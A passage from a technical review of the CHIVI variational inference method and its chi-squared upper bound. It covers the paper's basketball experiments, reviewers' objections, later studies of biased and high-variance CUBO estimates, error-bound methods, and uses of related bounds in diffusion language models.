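| Stephen Curry | 0.060 | 0.066 |
| DeMarcus Cousins | 0.073 | 0.082 |
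| LeBron James | 0.0825 | 0.0812 |
| Tim Duncan | 0.0849 | 0.0871 |

CHIVI's error is 11% lower for Cousins, 9% lower for Curry and 3% lower for Duncan, but 2% higher for James. Cousins took most of his shots near the basket, so much of the court had little data. On the uncertainty maps, CHIVI gives wider estimates in such areas, which fits the theory that standard variational inference should be most overconfident there. The text calls CHIVI "similar or better", which is fair given these numbers and more modest than the abstract's claim of more accurate variances.

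Reviewer 3 could not tell whether a difference of 0.006 for Curry was large. The final version doesn't discuss this, but its maps of uncertainty for Curry and Cousins use a color scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Both methods are typically off by less than one step, and the largest difference between them is less than a tenth of a step. The table has no error bars. Both algorithms rely on random sampling and would give slightly different answers if run again, so at least the smaller differences could be noise. The paper doesn't explain why it reports results for these four players out of 308.

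The table reports absolute differences, so it can't show whether CHIVI's remaining error comes from overestimating or underestimating the variance. If the true value is 0.5, estimates of 0.4 and 0.6 have the same error. Reviewer 2 asked for scatter plots of each method against HMC, which would have shown the direction of the error, and asked why the table had no results for EP. The final version has neither, so the only direct test of variance omits EP, CHIVI's main rival.

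The similarity of the two methods is a little surprising. If q was factorized, as in the Gaussian process experiment, the strong correlations between neighboring spots should have made the best χ² approximation much too wide. CHIVI may not have reached that optimum, because its rescaled gradient is biased when there are few samples. Readers can't check this, because the description of the experiment gives neither the form of q nor the number of samples.

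Two reviewers objected to treating overdispersion as an advantage. Reviewer 1 wrote that it is desirable only when it represents the posterior faithfully, and asked for a study of cases where it does harm. Reviewer 3 suggested calling the uncertainty estimates "more conservative" instead of better. The final paper doesn't include the study Reviewer 1 requested, and the claim of "improved posterior uncertainty" remains in the abstract. The basketball results support that claim somewhat, but only for a few players and by small margins.

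### Cost and noisy gradients

The paper doesn't report how long CHIVI takes in any of the experiments. Reviewer 3 asked for running times for CHIVI, standard variational inference and EP on the two classification problems, but the final version doesn't include them. This matters because variational inference is meant to save time, and an analyst who has time for a slow method could run HMC instead.

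The authors acknowledge that CHIVI's gradients have high variance, which suggests that the method could require considerable computation. They attribute the variance to exponentiating the bound and call reducing it an open research problem. Noisy gradients force an algorithm to take smaller steps or draw more samples, and either one slows it down. Reviewer 1 suspected that this was why the method had not been applied to more real-world problems, and also wanted a comparison with newer, lower-variance forms of standard variational inference. The paper compares CHIVI only with the basic black-box version from 2014.

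Reviewer 3 also doubted that reparameterization lowers the variance for this objective. Dieng and colleagues write in the appendix that it does so "empirically" but give no measurements. The same reviewer asked how sensitive the results were to the order n. Dieng and colleagues explain why they chose n = 2 but vary n only in the simulated sandwich plots, so its effect on test error and the basketball estimates is unknown.

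## Tests and uses by other researchers

Pradier, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2018), in *Challenges in Computing and Optimizing Upper Bounds of Marginal Likelihood*, tested CHIVI on a simple problem with a known answer, fitting one Gaussian, q, to another. The target had mean 0 and variance 1, and there were no data, so log p(x) was 0. In four runs, q had the right variance but its mean started at 1, 2, 4 or 10. In the other four, q had the right mean but its standard deviation started at 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 10.

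Standard variational inference found the target from all eight starting points. CHIVI failed from five of them with 100 samples per gradient and from three with a million. In several runs the estimated CUBO fell below 0, so it was no longer an upper bound. These runs minimized the estimated CUBO itself, but the exponentiated objective, whose gradients are unbiased, had similar problems.

### Why a narrow start fails

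Two of the eight starting points have no finite bound to estimate. If both distributions are Gaussian with the same mean, and v is q's variance divided by the target's, then

1 + χ²(p‖q) = v / √(2v − 1)

The CUBO is finite only if v is greater than one half. Starting standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5 give v = 0.01 and v = 0.25, so it is infinite at both. Any batch of samples still gives a finite estimate, and the optimizer uses only these estimates.

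When q starts with a standard deviation of 0.1, the optimizer narrows q when it should widen it. Widening q lowers a sample's weight only if the sample lies more than ten of q's standard deviations from the center, and even a million draws almost never include one beyond six. Narrowing q therefore lowers every sample's weight, and as q shrinks, the estimated CUBO falls without limit while the true CUBO stays infinite.

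A distant mean causes a different problem. If q has the right variance but a mean of 4, the CUBO is finite, at 8. But the values of z that dominate the average of w² lie around −4, eight standard deviations from the center of q. No practical number of samples would include them, so the estimate is far too low.

Pradier and colleagues recommend starting CHIVI from a good guess, either the peak of the posterior or the result of a few steps of standard variational inference. This helps when the mean of q is far from the posterior's, but it may not help when q is too narrow. For instance, in the earlier example of two correlated unknowns, the CUBO is infinite at the solution found by standard variational inference.

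### A small topic model

The same team also tried CHIVI on a topic model, which treats each document as a mixture of topics. The model had three topics and a vocabulary of three words. For a document of 100 words, CHIVI diverged from random starting points but converged when q started at the maximum-likelihood mixture. For a document with a single word, both kinds of start worked. A longer document gives a narrower posterior, which a random start is more likely to miss.

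They also fixed q and estimated its CUBO 20 times. For the one-word document, the true log p(x) is −1.10. With a q fitted by standard variational inference and 100 samples per estimate, the median estimate was −0.89. The middle 90% of estimates ran from −1.19 to −0.16, so at least one was below the true value. With 100,000 samples, the median rose to −0.31.

For the 100-word document, using more samples raised the median for a similar q from −24.59 to −23.15 and widened the range of estimates from 2.2 to 3.2. More samples normally narrow the range, but the smaller batches had missed the rare large weights, so their estimates were closer together than they should have been. The spread of repeated estimates would therefore mislead an analyst who used it to judge their accuracy.

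### How the difficulty grows with dimension

Both of these problems had at most two free unknowns. With more unknowns, the χ²-divergence becomes much harder to estimate because 1 + χ² multiplies across independent parts of a model. For the pair of unknowns in the earlier example, the smallest value of 1 + χ² under a factorized q is about 2.88. For fifty independent pairs of this kind, it is 2.88⁵⁰, or about 10²³. An importance sampling estimate of p(x) would then need about 10²³ samples to bring its standard error down to the size of p(x). KL(q‖p) adds across independent parts, so it grows only from 0.83 to about 42.

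Geffner and Domke (2021), in *On the Difficulty of Unbiased Alpha Divergence Minimization*, measured how this affects the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared length of the average gradient divided by the average squared length of the sampled gradient. A ratio of 1 means no noise. They studied a family of divergences indexed by α, where α = 0 gives KL(q‖p) and α = 2 gives the χ²-divergence.

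Their first theorem covers the case in which both the posterior and q are factorized. For KL(q‖p), the ratio for each unknown is the same as if it were the only one. For any other α, the ratio is multiplied by a further factor for every other unknown, and each factor is below 1 unless q already matches the posterior for that unknown. This happens because each sample's gradient is scaled by a power of its weight, which is a product over all the unknowns, so noise from every unknown enters the gradient for each one. With KL(q‖p), the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the terms for the other unknowns drop out.

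Suppose the posterior is a standard Gaussian in 128 dimensions and every standard deviation in q is 2. For each unknown, the ratio is 1/3 for KL(q‖p) but about 10⁻¹⁰ at α = 0.4, where Geffner and Domke calculate that matching the KL gradient would take about four billion samples per step. Their formula gives about 10⁻³⁷ for the χ²-divergence. They prove a similar result for Gaussians with full covariance matrices, where the ratio for KL(q‖p) falls only as 1/(d + 2) in d dimensions.

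They also ran the optimization for this target in 8, 32 and 128 dimensions, with up to 10,000 samples per step and a separately tuned step size for each setting. The optimization converged in about 30 steps in every case with KL(q‖p). With α = 1.5 in 32 dimensions, it had not meaningfully converged after 1,000 steps, even with 10,000 samples. In 128 dimensions it barely moved for any of the nonzero values of α they tried. They did not run α = 2, but their formula predicts it would do worse.

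These are easy problems, since q can match the target exactly and starts out too wide, which avoids the infinite variance that a narrow q causes. The theorems don't rule out better behavior for some other class of posteriors, but such a class would have to exclude simple Gaussians. The results also refine Dieng and colleagues' diagnosis that the gradients have high variance. Some of the runs failed with low-variance gradients because the true gradient was even smaller. Reducing the variance then helps only if it falls faster than the true gradient.

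### The gradient CHIVI used in practice

The theorems concern unbiased gradients, but Dieng and colleagues' experiments used a rescaled gradient, which divides each weight by the largest in the batch. Geffner and Domke (2021) tested it and four other biased gradients in *Empirical Evaluation of Biased Methods for Alpha Divergence Minimization*. Their target was a Gaussian in 10, 100 or 1,000 dimensions, with variances spread evenly up to 10. The approximation used a single variance for all the unknowns, so they could calculate its best value exactly.

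The other four methods came close to their optimum in 10 dimensions when given enough samples, but CHIVI missed its optimum even there. Geffner and Domke think the likely cause is the unusual rescaling, which makes CHIVI's gradient the only one of the five whose bias does not disappear as the number of samples grows.

Rescaling may cause this by changing the length of each step. If one weight dominates a batch, dividing by it leaves a step of roughly one sample's gradient, whereas if all K weights are similar, the step is the sum of K gradients. Batches that miss the large weights can therefore move q much further than batches that contain them, even though the large weights are the ones that indicate q is too narrow.

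In higher dimensions, the solutions moved closer to the one that minimizes KL(q‖p). The team saw this again in logistic regression with 120 unknowns, where all five methods estimated the means well but gave variances close to those of standard variational inference. Raising the number of samples from 10 to 1,000 made little difference. On a large model, CHIVI could therefore produce roughly the narrow approximation it was meant to replace. This may be why CHIVI and standard variational inference gave such similar results on the basketball data.

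Geffner and Domke consider this an appealing way to fail, since the standard solution is at least reasonable. But users cannot tell from the output that the objective has changed.

### When a mass-covering divergence helps

Because of these problems, Dhaka, Catalina and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges and Opportunities in High-dimensional Variational Inference*, recommend mass-covering divergences only for easy posteriors with few unknowns. In their tests on real models, minimizing KL(p‖q) gave better results in low dimensions, but minimizing KL(q‖p) was better above about ten unknowns or whenever the family of approximations was complicated.

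The evidence for the first half of that advice does not extend to CHIVI. The team minimized the χ²-divergence using 200 samples per step, starting from the standard solution, but the optimization failed to converge even with about ten unknowns, so they left it out of the comparisons on real data. The low-dimensional gains were also in estimated means and variances, not in prediction. On a dataset with only five unknowns, the log-likelihood of held-out data was −71.1 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, −71.2 for KL(q‖p) and −110 for KL(p‖q).

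Their explanation rests on the largest importance weights. It uses a number k, which an analyst can estimate from samples, to describe how heavy the upper tail of the weights is. If k is above 0.7, even a million samples usually give an average well below the true one. Squaring the weights doubles k, so estimates of the χ²-divergence become unreliable once k passes 0.35. This affects even unbiased estimates, which are right on average only because a few rare batches give enormous values, while almost every batch gives a value that is too low.

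A wider q doesn't solve the problem in high dimensions. Most of the probability of a high-dimensional Gaussian lies in a thin shell away from its center. If q is too wide, its shell lies outside the posterior's, and few of its samples land where the posterior has probability. The team therefore recommends keeping KL(q‖p) and improving the family of distributions used for q. Their default is a normalizing flow, which transforms a simple distribution into a more complicated one through a series of invertible steps, followed by importance sampling to correct the remaining error.

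### Turning the two bounds into error limits

The CUBO may still be useful for checking an approximation. In *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds*, Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues (2020) use it with the ELBO to bound how far an approximation's means and standard deviations can be from the true ones.

They first show that a small divergence guarantees neither an accurate mean nor an accurate variance. KL(q‖p) can be below 0.12 while the posterior's variance exceeds q's by an arbitrarily large factor. In their example, q is a standard Gaussian and the posterior has such heavy tails that its variance is nearly infinite. Similarly, the χ²-divergence can be below 0.5 while q's variance is too large by any factor and its mean is off by any number of posterior standard deviations. A divergence compares probabilities and ignores distance, so a little probability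 in the wrong place counts the same however far away it is.

Their method adds the missing information about distance in three steps:

1. Since the ELBO is never above log p(x), twice the gap between the CUBO and the ELBO is at least log(1 + χ²). The two bounds can come from different approximations.
2. Combining this limit with a measure of how spread out q is gives a limit on the Wasserstein distance, which describes how far probability would have to move to turn q into the posterior.
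3. The error in the mean, and in each standard deviation, can't exceed that distance.

To keep the CUBO finite, they replace the Gaussian q with a product of t-distributions, which have heavier tails. This deals with one cause of the failures that Pradier and colleagues found.

One of their tests is a regression with two strongly correlated coefficients. The table gives the total error in the two standard deviations and the method's limit on that error. The overall scale of the posterior is about 0.93.

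| Approximation | Actual error | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Factorized, standard variational inference | 0.73 | 4.4 |
| Factorized, CHIVI | 0.09 | 8.4 |
| Full covariance, standard variational inference | below 0.01 | 0.39 |

This is the clearest independent support for CHIVI's main claim. With the same factorized family, CHIVI cut the error by a factor of eight. But standard variational inference with a full covariance matrix was even more accurate, and the extra parameters add almost no computation in a problem this small.

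The limits are valid here but very loose. CHIVI's limit is about nine times the scale of the posterior, and it is larger than the limit for the standard fit, which is much worse. A second test used a model with ten unknowns to estimate coaching effects at eight schools. The method limited the error to 15, when the actual error in the means was 0.14. For a badly parameterized version of the same model, the limit was 983, which signaled a problem. The method of Huggins and colleagues can detect a poor fit, but its limits are rarely tight enough to certify a good one.

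The limits also depend on an estimated CUBO. Huggins and colleagues trust that estimate if k is at most 0.7. The later analysis by Dhaka, Huggins and colleagues implies a stricter cutoff of 0.35 for squared weights. The better eight-schools fit, with an estimated k of 0.55, would fail the stricter cutoff, while CHIVI's regression fit, at 0.34, would just pass.

Ji and Shen (2019), in *Stochastic Variational Inference via Upper Bound*, proposed the upper bound log p(x) + KL(p‖q). They call it tighter than the CUBO, but their estimates of it were higher than CHIVI's on all five of their datasets. The bound is not always tighter, since in the example with two unknowns its best value is 0.83 and the best CUBO is 0.53.

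### Upper bounds for diffusion language models

More recently, researchers have used these bounds with diffusion language models, which generate text by starting with masked tokens and filling them in, often several at a time. The probability of a finished text is an average over all the ways of filling it in, and there are usually too many to add up. Researchers normally use the ELBO instead, as they do for p(x) in a Bayesian model.

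In *SPG*, Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues (2025) use an upper bound to train such models by reinforcement learning. Training should make good answers more probable and bad ones less probable. Raising the ELBO works for good answers because it is a lower bound on the log probability. Lowering the ELBO doesn't work as well for bad answers, since the bound can drop while the probability stays the same. The team therefore minimizes an upper bound for answers that score below average. The objection that minimizing an upper bound favors models that explain the data worse doesn't apply here, because a lower probability is the goal.

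They derive the bound from Li and Turner's Rényi bound and don't cite the CHIVI paper. The bound's sampled estimate is biased in the same way as the CUBO's. They tried a looser bound with an unbiased estimate, but it performed worse, so they kept the biased one. Their final method averages the upper bound with the ELBO for bad answers, which makes training more stable. The table compares the three choices by accuracy in percent, with the rest of the method unchanged.

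| Bound used for bad answers | GSM8K (math) | MATH500 (math) | Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELBO | 80.9 | 37.4 | 67.1 | 82.4 |
| Upper bound | 81.6 | 36.7 | 69.3 | 86.1 |
| Average of the two | 83.1 | 38.4 | 69.9 | 90.0 |

The upper bound alone helps on three of the four tests, and the mixture helps on all four. SPG's lead over earlier methods is larger, at 18 points on Countdown and 27 on Sudoku, but much of it comes from other changes. For example, a new way of masking tokens raised accuracy on Countdown by 24 points when the team used the upper bound alone.

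Ivanov, Kholkin and colleagues (2026), in *TUBE*, measure these models instead of training them. They identify the SPG bound as a form of the CUBO and object to its bias. Their alternative uses the inequality with which Kuleshov and Ermon removed the logarithm. Kuleshov and Ermon applied it to the average squared weight, but TUBE applies it to p(x) itself, which avoids squaring the weights. For any positive number ψ,

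log p(x) ≤ log ψ + (p(x) − ψ)/ψ

The right side is linear in p(x), so an unbiased estimate of p(x) gives an unbiased estimate of the bound for any number of samples. The closer ψ is to p(x), the tighter the bound. The team sets ψ by averaging over a separate set of samples.

They tested it on diffusion models that generate text in short blocks. With blocks of four tokens, filled in one at a time, there are only 24 possible orderings, so they could calculate the exact probability of the text. They report perplexity, which falls as probability rises, so an upper bound on probability becomes a lower bound on perplexity. The exact perplexity was 18.46. TUBE gave a lower bound of 17.74, and the CUBO gave 17.50. An ordinary left-to-right model scored 17.54, so only TUBE's bound was tight enough to show that the diffusion model was worse.

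When the models filled in several tokens at once, the CUBO estimates were often closer to the reference value than TUBE's. Ivanov and colleagues still advise against relying on CUBO, because some of its estimates fell below the reference value when fewer orderings were sampled. TUBE's guarantee also holds only on average, so a single estimate can be too low. TUBE also needs a good guess for ψ, which is hard to get for a long text because its total probability is tiny. The team therefore tested TUBE only on models that work in blocks of at most 16 tokens.
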